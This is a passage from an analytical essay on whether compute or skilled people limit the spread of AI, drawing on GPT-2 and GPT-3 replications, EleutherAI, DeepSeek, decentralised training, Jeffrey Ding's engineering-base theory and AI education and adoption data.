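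If gw is right, a lack of know-how held back OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers, more than a lack of chips did for two years. That supports premise 3 at the frontier, but only for people who can fix the largest training runs. OpenAI already employed some of the best of these people, so more graduates of a free course would probably not have helped.

The measurements could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects loss per token, but it did so about two years before the sudden fall.

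Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and raised the same problem. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a later METR note, says that two broad capability indices have not sped up as OpenAI's loss curve has. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that OpenAI's finished models are improving seven times as fast.

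More direct evidence of powerful unpublished methods comes from Magic, a small AI company. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its engineers matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model before post-training, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $0.5 million and used about half of GPT-3's training compute, which would take sixteen H100s roughly four months at the speed assumed above. A run ten times as large cost about $4 million and produced a model that predicted unseen text better than any public base model.

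Magic's engineers attribute their advantage to dozens of changes to the network, the optimizer and the data. They had been working on the problem since at least late 2024, when their early attempts at larger runs kept failing. Small experiments were not a reliable guide. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes cutting the record in a contest to train a very small model from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, but Magic found that many tricks from this contest don't help large models. The advantage ranged from 15 to 127 times across the main tests and models, and was smaller or absent in subjects Magic had given low priority, such as local news.

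Unpublished techniques probably matter more now than in early 2025, at least in pretraining. A small team with good enough methods can compete with open models despite having far fewer chips. It is unclear whether it could do the same against OpenAI, because OpenAI has better methods of its own and far more compute.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Magic's result seems to conflict with a more pessimistic analysis from April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which considers developers with about a tenth of a frontier company's compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A technique narrows this gap only if it helps the poorer developers more than the richer ones. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

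Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers can make up for having less compute with better ideas. Scarcity may push them to take risks on efficient designs, but testing ideas also takes compute, and most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers.

Copying an AI system costs less than inventing one, and is sometimes quick. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leading developers keep improving their systems while others train copies, and rich companies can also copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their methods.

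Distillation favours followers because someone else has paid to develop the stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that it makes a developer several times as efficient, but less than ten times. Distillation works less well for smaller models. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Frontier companies could reduce the benefit by keeping their strongest models to themselves.

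Epoch AI concludes that developers with little computing power can narrow the gap with those who have more, but probably not close it. That is plausible for developers in general, but Magic's fiftyfold saving shows that Epoch AI may underestimate how much a few unusually good teams can gain from their own ideas.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks small in user ratings, but these are a poor measure of the ability to do a week of programming or prove a new theorem, because many everyday questions have answers that can't get much better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as effectively closed. On Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and DeepSeek's had 1,424. On the usual scale for such ratings, that difference means people would prefer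 Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time.

How much compute the followers can get depends partly on policy. American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, though companies can get around them by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. Epoch AI thinks the controls and China's lag in making its own chips will probably keep Chinese developers from gaining much ground in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening. If tighter controls made Chinese developers fall further behind while they kept the same engineers and published research, that would be good evidence that a lack of chips limits them more than a lack of trained people.

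### How past frontiers come within reach

Small groups have much better prospects if they aim for a fixed level of performance rather than try to keep up with the frontier. The next table is based on a 2023 frontier model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for GPT-4. It assumes that better methods keep halving the compute needed for the same performance every eight months, the average rate between 2012 and 2023, and that the compute used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year.

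| Year | Compute to match the 2023 model (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s | Compute of a frontier run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 40 years | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 years | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 3 × 10²³ | 7 months | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 4 × 10²² | 4 weeks | 3 × 10²⁹ |

On these trends, a group with the same sixteen chips goes from having no chance of matching the 2023 model to matching it in a month. Over the same six years, the computing power used in frontier training runs grows more than 15,000-fold, and frontier companies also benefit from the better methods. Pilz and colleagues described these as the access and performance effects.

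Neither trend is certain to continue. Cost or a lack of electricity could slow the growth in compute, and Mertens and colleagues expect that this would also slow progress at the frontier. A group with a recipe as good as Magic's would already be ahead of what the table shows.

Most groups have little reason to train an old model again, because they can pay to use a better one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of model performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The exceptions are groups that want a model nobody else controls. Some of them would misuse it, and a capability that was dangerous in 2023 will still be dangerous when they need only sixteen chips to reproduce it.

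Premise 3 becomes more accurate as the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability falls. Thousands of organisations can afford $500,000 worth of chips, but many don't employ anyone who could keep a seven-month training run on course. Hiring one more research engineer could enable them to build a model at that level, whereas a group trying to match the current frontier would still be short of chips.

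## Groups that built large models from public knowledge

If conclusion A is right and very many people could build advanced systems, small groups with little money should have matched the leading developers fairly often. Several such groups have tried. An early test came in 2019, when OpenAI published a paper about a new language model but refused to release the model.

### Students who copied GPT-2

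OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The company worried about misuse, so it withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and released one with 124 million. According to OpenAI's update that August, it released larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied the risks. This plan could work only as long as others couldn't train their own GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 in spring 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he writes that he had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never used a transformer or Google's AI chips, called TPUs. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google gave him about a week of free access to the most expensive part, a cluster of TPUs more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

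Leahy had the hardware and had followed the paper closely, so he assumed that his model was about as good as OpenAI's. In an *Addendum*, he reported that it was far worse. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely words. On one standard test, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and Leahy's model had 109. He had also made beginner's mistakes when testing the model, such as letting training text into the test data, and he learned the true scores with OpenAI's help.

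OpenAI hadn't published its training code, so Leahy guessed some settings, including how the learning rate should change during training. He also used a different optimizer because Adam's running averages didn't fit in memory. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but decided to stop and not release the model.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better a few months later. They had no experience with language models either. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues describe collecting training text by following links from popular Reddit posts, as OpenAI had done. Google again provided the computing, worth about $50,000. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and they put it online while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

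Unlike Leahy, the Brown students started from working code. Researchers in Seattle had published the code for Grover, a similar model, and the students kept nearly all of its settings. They also had two professors as co-authors, so the code may not explain the whole difference. But it plausibly supplied details missing from the paper, as a visit to a working TEA laser did for Collins's physicists.

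Gokaslan and Cohen concluded that an "overwhelming number" of people could copy GPT-2. They had shown that the skills were easy to acquire, but few students could have paid $50,000 for the compute. Compute was the scarce resource in both projects, and both relied on Google to donate it. Organisations with their own chips did not have this problem. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

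Withholding the model therefore delayed public access to one like it by about six months. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop replication. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models without its help. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### EleutherAI's volunteers

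GPT-3 was much harder to reproduce. The model, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That July, Leahy and others started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, to build a public version.

In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the group's early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They report that a few people with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks. This gives premise 2 some anecdotal support. These newcomers could also read all the experienced members' discussions and ask them questions, which people studying alone can't do.

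OpenAI had not released its training data, so EleutherAI's volunteers assembled 800 gigabytes of text themselves. According to the group's history of its first year, CoreWeave, a young cloud company, offered it free GPUs if it thanked the company prominently and published the model. By mid-2021 the volunteers had code that they believed could train a model as large as GPT-3, but a worldwide GPU shortage delayed them. They used spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

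Their largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens. By the rule of six, that takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's total. The volunteers spent two weeks getting the connections between the GPUs to work properly. They also crashed the run more than once by forgetting to move saved copies of the model off a disk before it filled up. At its release, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model anyone could download, but it was weaker than GPT-3, which was by then almost two years old.

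With more chips, the team might have been able to build a full-sized GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the team's model, told Ben Cottier, a researcher studying how such models spread, that he thought there was a 40–50% chance the team already had the skills. Cottier thought Black was overconfident, because the team would have run into problems it had never seen, but he still put the chance at more than 20%.

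After that, EleutherAI ran short of people. Many of its leading members left in 2022, including two who joined OpenAI and others who joined a company that made image generators. In its history of its second year, EleutherAI explains that it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. So it could teach hobbyists to train large models, but it couldn't keep them. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and, with better models freely available, shifted its attention from building models to studying them.

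### How GPT-3 spread

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, examined nine models, including GPT-3, to find out what helped other developers catch up and what held them back. The table shows seven of the attempts that followed GPT-3, with approximate dates.

| Model | Builders | Delay after GPT-3 | Who paid for the compute | Compared with GPT-3 |
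|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7 months | DeepMind | Better |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei, Peking University and others | 7 months | The developers, with state funding | Worse |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup | 1 year | Investors | Similar |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 months | CoreWeave | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 23 months | Meta | Equal |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and academic volunteers | 26 months | French research agencies | Similar |
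| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 27 months | Zhipu AI | Probably better |

Only Meta and EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3. The others tried to improve on it or adapt it, for example to Chinese, but their projects still show who was able to build a model like it. Universities took part in three of the seven projects, always in partnership with a company. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, volunteer group or very small company had built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

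Cottier concluded that access to compute was the biggest obstacle, followed by expertise. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. He recognised that salaries are a poor measure of how hard it is to find the right people, and he also estimated how far money could make up for inexperience. With about $2 million for compute, a group would have needed the skills and hardware of the top three to seven AI companies, because the budget left room for hardly any mistakes. With about $10 million, it could have managed with four people who had a combined two years of full-time experience.

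Two years of experience among four people averages six months each, but Cottier meant experience training models with at least a billion parameters. In 2022, few people could get that without working for a large developer or a group like EleutherAI, so the low average supports premise 2 less than it seems to. The cost of mistakes also limits how far conclusion A extends, because many more people could have learned the skills than could have obtained $10 million.

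PanGu-alpha shows that money and partners weren't always enough. The model had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but Cottier estimates that its training used only 5 × 10²² FLOP. By the rule of six, that is enough for about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Stanford's scaling assignment teaches students to avoid this kind of imbalance between model size and training data. Cottier couldn't tell whether the team had run out of time or money, or had hit a technical problem it couldn't fix.

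### Being first and coming second

Replicating GPT-3 was much cheaper than creating it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, while Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. Newer chips account for much of the saving, since Meta's GPUs could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Meta also benefited from free software for training across many GPUs, which other developers had released in the meantime.

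Groups that come second also avoid much of the search. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to build something, each costs $5 million to test, and only one works. A group that tries them in random order will test 5.5 on average and spend $27.5 million. A group that has read which one works will spend $5 million. A group that knows only that one of them works still has to search, but it no longer risks spending $50 million on something impossible, so it can find investors much more easily.

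Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they were held back because they didn't realise how useful such a model would be, or how reliably models would improve with size. He thinks the publicity around GPT-3 sped up the developers who followed more than anything else did, including free compute and open-source tools. He guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months longer to build such a model, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

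Replications can show how many groups are able to reproduce a large model, but they are weak evidence of how many could have built it first. The number of groups following the first developers grew quickly. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 81 models from 18 countries that had used more than 10²³ FLOP. Cottier had used the same threshold to define models like GPT-3, but the count also includes other kinds of AI, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo. Cottier had predicted that about 20 more developers would build language models like GPT-3 by August 2024. The count can't confirm his figure because one company may have made several of the models, but it shows that this level of compute was no longer rare.

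### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is the strongest case for conclusion A because it got much closer to the frontier than EleutherAI did. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money in finance, founded the Chinese company in 2023. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* quotes him describing the team as recent graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and a few people who had graduated some years earlier.

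Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tested the popular idea that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. They looked up the researchers credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic research. These researchers had a median of 249 citations, compared with 338 for those credited on OpenAI's o1 report. The 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501. More than half of the DeepSeek researchers with known careers had only ever studied or worked in China.

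These figures call for some caution. The catalogue places some of DeepSeek's authors at Boston Children's Hospital and other American medical institutions, so it has probably confused a few of them with other people of the same name. That would inflate the citation counts and the number of authors with experience abroad. The author lists also include people who labelled data or worked on the business side. Citations measure academic research rather than experience of training large models.

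Liang's account and the study are compatible, because someone in the fifth year of a doctorate can be young and new to industry yet have years of research training and several well-cited papers. DeepSeek is good evidence that a company can build a frontier team without hiring from OpenAI or Google, but it provides little evidence that people can join such a team after a few months of free courses.

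DeepSeek has also kept its people, which EleutherAI couldn't do. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors, 31 of whom worked on all seven. The same number had worked on all of the first five, so these are apparently the same 31 people, with more than two years' experience of building models together. The median author now had 681 citations, though partly because so many researchers had cited DeepSeek's own papers.

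High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid for DeepSeek's staff and chips. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes the fund as DeepSeek's only source of funding and values it at $8 billion. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million, but this covered only the final run. Zegart and Johnston report that experts put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. A small group that budgeted $6 million to repeat DeepSeek's success would have nothing left for experiments, and Cottier's estimates suggest that only the most experienced teams can work without experiments.

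By autumn 2026 DeepSeek had come closer still to the frontier, at least on some tests. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a broad set of questions and tasks, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap between the best Chinese and American models was therefore about 3%, down from 15% at the start of the year. But only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and one test can't establish that two models are equally good at everything. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that early outside tests pointed to better performance for the price rather than a clear lead in ability.

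Other developers can learn a lot from DeepSeek's success. Anyone can download V4.1 Flash and use it commercially, and the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), covers the network's design, the optimizer and the training infrastructure. The design matters a great deal. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reports that the model outscored DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has almost three times as many parameters, on an index of general ability.

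### Reasoning models for a few dollars

After DeepSeek released R1, several small groups made reasoning models very cheaply. The best known is s1, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made in early 2025. They collected 1,000 difficult questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each, and trained an existing model to imitate that reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $21 at $3 per GPU-hour. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 57%, compared with R1's 79.8%.

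The price excludes the cost of developing the models that s1 depended on. The researchers started from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that training took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researchers' own 26-minute training run on sixteen H100s took at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the speed assumed in the previous section, so Alibaba had done more than 99.99% of the combined computation. Google had paid to develop the model that wrote the examples.

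The GRPO run on two rented GPUs, described earlier, also started from a Qwen model, though it didn't copy a stronger model's reasoning. Projects like these show that a few skilled people can add a valuable ability to a model for less than the price of a textbook, but not that the same people could build the underlying model. These groups most needed a good open-weight model, and without one they would have had to look for a sponsor, as EleutherAI did in 2020.

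### Pooled chips and public supercomputers

Volunteers could try to do without a sponsor by connecting their own computers over the internet, but ordinary training requires every machine to share its gradients at every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, this means sending about 20 gigabytes, which takes 27 minutes at 100 megabits a second. Over a run of 250,000 steps, sending the data alone would take more than 12 years.

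Engineers can avoid most of this traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before sharing changes. If the sites share only once every 100 steps, the 12 years fall to about seven weeks. The startup Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The computers were on three continents and belonged to many contributors.

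By the rule of six, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek used for V3 at around the same time. The contributors supplied data-centre GPUs rather than gaming PCs. Decentralised training lets people combine chips that are far apart, which could make it harder to restrict large runs by monitoring individual data centres. But a group would still have to persuade the owners of thousands of GPUs to lend them for months.

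Governments can supply that much compute more easily. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as training DeepSeek-V3. The developers also published their data and training code, which provide a full recipe for training at a scale that few public institutions have reached.

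Apertus was nevertheless much weaker than DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics and programming, even though V3 was nine months older. This was partly because the Swiss team chose to leave out text from websites that object to AI training and to devote about 40% of its data to languages other than English. Those choices served goals that English-language tests don't measure. DeepSeek also had a more efficient design, in which each token uses only a small part of the network, and had put more work into post-training. To match V3, the Swiss team would have needed better mathematics and programming data and more of the methods that DeepSeek's team had spent two years developing, rather than more compute.

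## How training many engineers affects the use of AI across an economy

Few people who take a free deep learning course will help train a model as large as Apertus. Many more could help a hospital, bank or factory use an existing model, which takes a practitioner's skills and much less compute. So premise 3, that trained people are the limiting factor, may be closer to the truth for the spread of AI use than for the spread of the ability to build it.

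### Ding's theory of engineers and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a historical case for this view. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, an essay that draws on his 2024 book, he describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in a great many industries, and pays off fully only when those industries make inventions of their own. Electricity, for example, did much more for productivity once factories had reorganised around it. Ding's theory has two premises and a conclusion:

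- General-purpose technologies raise a country's economic power by making many industries more productive, which can take decades.
- They spread through those industries only if many ordinary engineers can adapt them to each one.
- So in the long run, institutions that widen the base of engineers matter more than a few leading companies.

Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, discussed in four reviews and his reply in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Britain led the first because it had many mechanical and civil engineers, some of whom learned from night lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools through almost all its manufacturing. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but computers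 spread faster through the American economy, which had more people with computer science training. Ding also compared software engineering education with the spread of computers in a larger group of countries.

Three rivalries are a small sample, and the countries differed in many ways besides their engineers. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan fell short mainly because it had far fewer people and put off economic reforms. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65%. He thereby answers Kang's point about population but not the one about reforms.

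Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, objects that the theory explains the past but is little help with the present, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Ding cites some early evidence from a study of job advertisements, which found that machine learning was more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. The long delay is a harder problem. A country slow to adopt AI in 2026 could still lead in 2046, so today's figures can't refute the theory.

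Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen complain that Ding recognises good training institutions only after seeing which countries did well. Ding accepts that he hasn't specified what these institutions must look like, and says that only their function of giving more people systematic engineering knowledge has stayed the same. Free online courses could serve this function as the night lectures did, but his historical cases predate them and so can't show whether they do.

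### How Ding measures the base for AI

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding counted universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. He used this measure rather than simply counting graduates because the quality of computer science degrees varies too much. In 2020–21, 159 American universities met this standard, compared with 29 Chinese ones. He also divided the indicators in a 2020 ranking of countries into those for producing new technology and those for spreading it. China's average rank was 13.8 for producing technology and 47.2 for spreading it, while America's was 11.9 and 26.9.

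The first measure is an odd choice for this theory because conference papers indicate research ability, while Ding argues that ordinary engineers matter more than star researchers. His count also gives a university with 100 AI students the same weight as one with 5,000. Tom Brown and Daniel Ziegler retrained largely without professors, so a college with a competent teacher and Stanford's free lectures could probably produce practitioners even if nobody there had published a paper. The measure may therefore make China's base look smaller than it was.

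### AI degrees in China

Those figures are also at least five years old, and China has greatly expanded AI education. The education ministry approved the first 35 AI degree programmes in 2018, and by 2026 more than 600 universities had one, according to ministry data in *Universities cater to AI study demand* (Zou, 2026). *Universities rush to offer AI majors* (Zou, 2025) had already reported over 626 institutions with AI-related degrees, so the fastest growth may be over, unless the two counts use different definitions. Universities are still adding places, however. China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026) reports that Southeast University planned to take 600 more undergraduates, though not all of them for AI.

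The government can make such changes quickly because the education ministry has the final say on which programmes public universities offer, as Times Higher Education's *Can China’s universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* explains. In April 2026 the ministry and four other departments published a plan to make AI a foundation course throughout higher education. Ningbo University already requires every major to offer at least one course that combines AI with its own subject.

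More degrees don't necessarily mean more or better teaching. The research institute MyCOS found that universities often create AI schools by merging existing computer science, big data and automation programmes. Ding cites a white paper, co-written by the technology company Baidu, which found that many Chinese universities lack the computing power and data for practical work. He also says China has less than half as many AI practitioners as America. China's labour ministry has reported a shortage of 5 million AI workers, and the consultancy McKinsey expects a shortage of up to 4 million by 2030. Numbers that large must include many people who would work with AI but couldn't train a network.

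### What limits teaching in American colleges

In the United States, many colleges can't offer enough AI courses to meet demand. In 2024 the Computing Research Association surveyed large computing departments. Of the 56 that replied, 95% named a lack of teachers as the top obstacle to offering more AI courses. Most did not require an AI course for a general computing degree, and only 34% had offered more than two undergraduate AI courses that year. The survey left out small colleges, where the shortage is probably worse.

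The association then held 32 online discussions with 202 people involved in AI education, from 130 colleges and universities and 12 companies and non-profits. Its report, *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025), describes several obstacles:

- **Teachers.** Colleges struggle to compete with companies for AI specialists. One department had only three faculty members in total.
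- **Time.** Lecturers have to update their courses every year, often unpaid, while promotion depends on grants and publications.
- **Computing.** Researchers use most of the GPUs at universities that have them. Cloud services can be unpredictable, and some student projects used up a whole class's allowance in a weekend.
- **Technical staff.** GPUs are of little use without someone to maintain them, and companies hire away people who can.
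- **Mathematics.** Students may have to finish several mathematics courses before they can try AI, and some lose interest. Many participants wanted a single applied course instead.

The association chose participants already committed to AI education, so they were likely to favour more spending on it. It also used Google's Gemini to summarise the transcripts. One researcher read all of them and others checked samples, but the team couldn't rule out invented details. Still, the complaints about teachers match the earlier survey, and those about GPUs match what people found when they tried to follow CS336 at home.

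Free courses could relieve some of this pressure by helping teachers. Textbooks go out of date so quickly that some lecturers put courses together from blog posts and colleagues' materials. A course like CS336 would save them much of that work, though they would still have to find GPUs and answer students' questions.

Students of other subjects often can't get into AI courses in computing departments, so other departments have started their own. At one university, about half the AI courses were in fields such as economics and environmental engineering. Participants worried about the quality of these courses. But if Ding is right, the courses may be particularly valuable. For example, a water company may get more from an environmental engineer who can train a simple model than from an AI graduate with no experience of water treatment.

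### Where trained people go

A degree programme adds to a country's base of engineers only if enough of its graduates stay or return. People who come back from abroad can also bring tacit knowledge. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad, and notes that such knowledge is hard to absorb without the underlying skills.

Japan sent 46,497 students to the United States in 2000 and 13,959 in 2023, a fall of 70%, according to Kang, who sees this as part of a wider turn inwards. The figures cover all subjects, so they are only a rough guide to AI. China can evidently train some of its best AI researchers at home, judging by DeepSeek's staff, but we can't infer from one very selective company where most Chinese graduates end up.

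Moves within a country can also reduce the number of people it trains. If an AI company hires a lecturer who teaches 100 students a year, the company gains one engineer, but the country may lose 100 future practitioners a year until the college replaces the lecturer.

### Whether ready-made products need local engineers

AI may differ from machine tools in a way that weakens Ding's theory. A factory needed engineers to fit a machine tool to its products, but anyone with a browser can use a chatbot, and a small firm may get AI in the accounting software it already has. Wei and Solingen come close to this objection when they ask whether AI could drive its own spread by replacing workers.

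The effect of training more engineers depends on how many firms can manage with ready-made AI products. Suppose a country has 300,000 firms, each needs a custom AI system, and each system takes four engineers one year to build. With 60,000 engineers, 15,000 firms get a system each year, and the last firms wait 20 years. Doubling the number of engineers cuts this to 10 years. But if ready-made products suit 80% of the firms, the original engineers can serve the remaining 60,000 in four years. In this case, good products would shorten the wait more than doubling the number of engineers would, though the firms still waiting might be the hospitals and factories with the most to gain.

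Microsoft estimates how many people of working age use generative AI products such as ChatGPT. The first figures in the next table come mainly from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The others come from two news reports on the following quarter, one in Thai by the agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) and one in Chinese by IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

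| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |

The United States ranks only 21st in AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* concludes that leading in AI development and infrastructure doesn't by itself bring broad use. Ding would agree, but the ranking fits poorly with his claim that training many engineers helps AI spread through an economy. By his measure, the United States had a far larger base of AI education than China, and presumably than the Emirates, yet people in the Emirates are more than twice as likely to use AI products. South Korea rose from 25th place to 12th in about a year, too fast for new degree programmes to explain. Microsoft attributes the rise to government policy,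 among other causes.

Ready-made products clearly aren't enough, because the rate of AI use in Thailand is less than a fifth of the rate in the Emirates. The rate averages 28.8% in richer countries and 16.2% in developing ones, and the gap is widening. Income, internet access and general schooling probably explain much of the difference. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* also describes a significant gap within the United States, between cities and the countryside.

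These figures also measure something different from what Ding has in mind. They count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same way as an engineer who uses one to redesign a production line. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the estimates exclude AI built into other software, though many companies may get AI that way. Coverage is also poor in parts of China, so the figures can't show whether China is still slow to adopt AI.

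Evidence about companies is more favourable to Ding. His essay describes a 2023 Chinese media report on why many firms weren't really using large models. The models did poorly on specialised industrial tasks, adapting them took too much labour and money, and firms couldn't tell which model worked best. Models have become much better and cheaper since then, so the first two problems should be smaller. Solving the third still requires someone who can test a model on the firm's own data and notice when the results are misleading. One practitioner could do this for many firms.

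### How to test whether free courses lead to wider use

Comparing countries won't show whether free technical courses cause wider use of AI. Rich countries tend to have better schools, faster internet, more engineers and more people with time to study online. Wider use of AI could also lead people to take courses, for example when their employer has just bought an AI system. Ding's comparison of software engineering education and computer use comes closer, but it concerns an earlier technology and can't separate the effect of free courses from that of the rest of a country's education.

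An experiment could isolate the effect of deep learning training on companies' use of AI and their productivity. Researchers could recruit 400 medium-sized firms that have no AI engineers and give them all the same AI products and budget. In half the firms, chosen at random, two employees would each get 200 paid hours to take a free deep learning course. In the other half, two employees would spend the same time on general business training. After two years, the researchers would compare how many firms in each group used AI regularly, what they used it for, and how much their output per worker had changed.

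Both groups would have the products, so any difference would come from the technical training. If the first group used AI no more widely or productively than the second, ready-made products would seem to be enough for companies of that size. If the first group did much better, the next step would be to repeat the experiment without paid study time, because most people who take free courses have to study in the evenings.

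## AI systems as teachers and as substitutes for trained people

People who study deep learning at home can now get some of the help that used to require a teacher. When an automatic test rejects their answer to a Stanford assignment, a chatbot can often explain why, and it can also write the answer for them. If AI helps people learn faster, more of them will become competent within months, which supports premise 2. But human learning time matters less if people can use AI to build models without becoming competent themselves.

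### A trial of learning with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help with a task affects learning. In this trial for Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers used a Python library that was new to them and then took a quiz on it. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant for the programming task.

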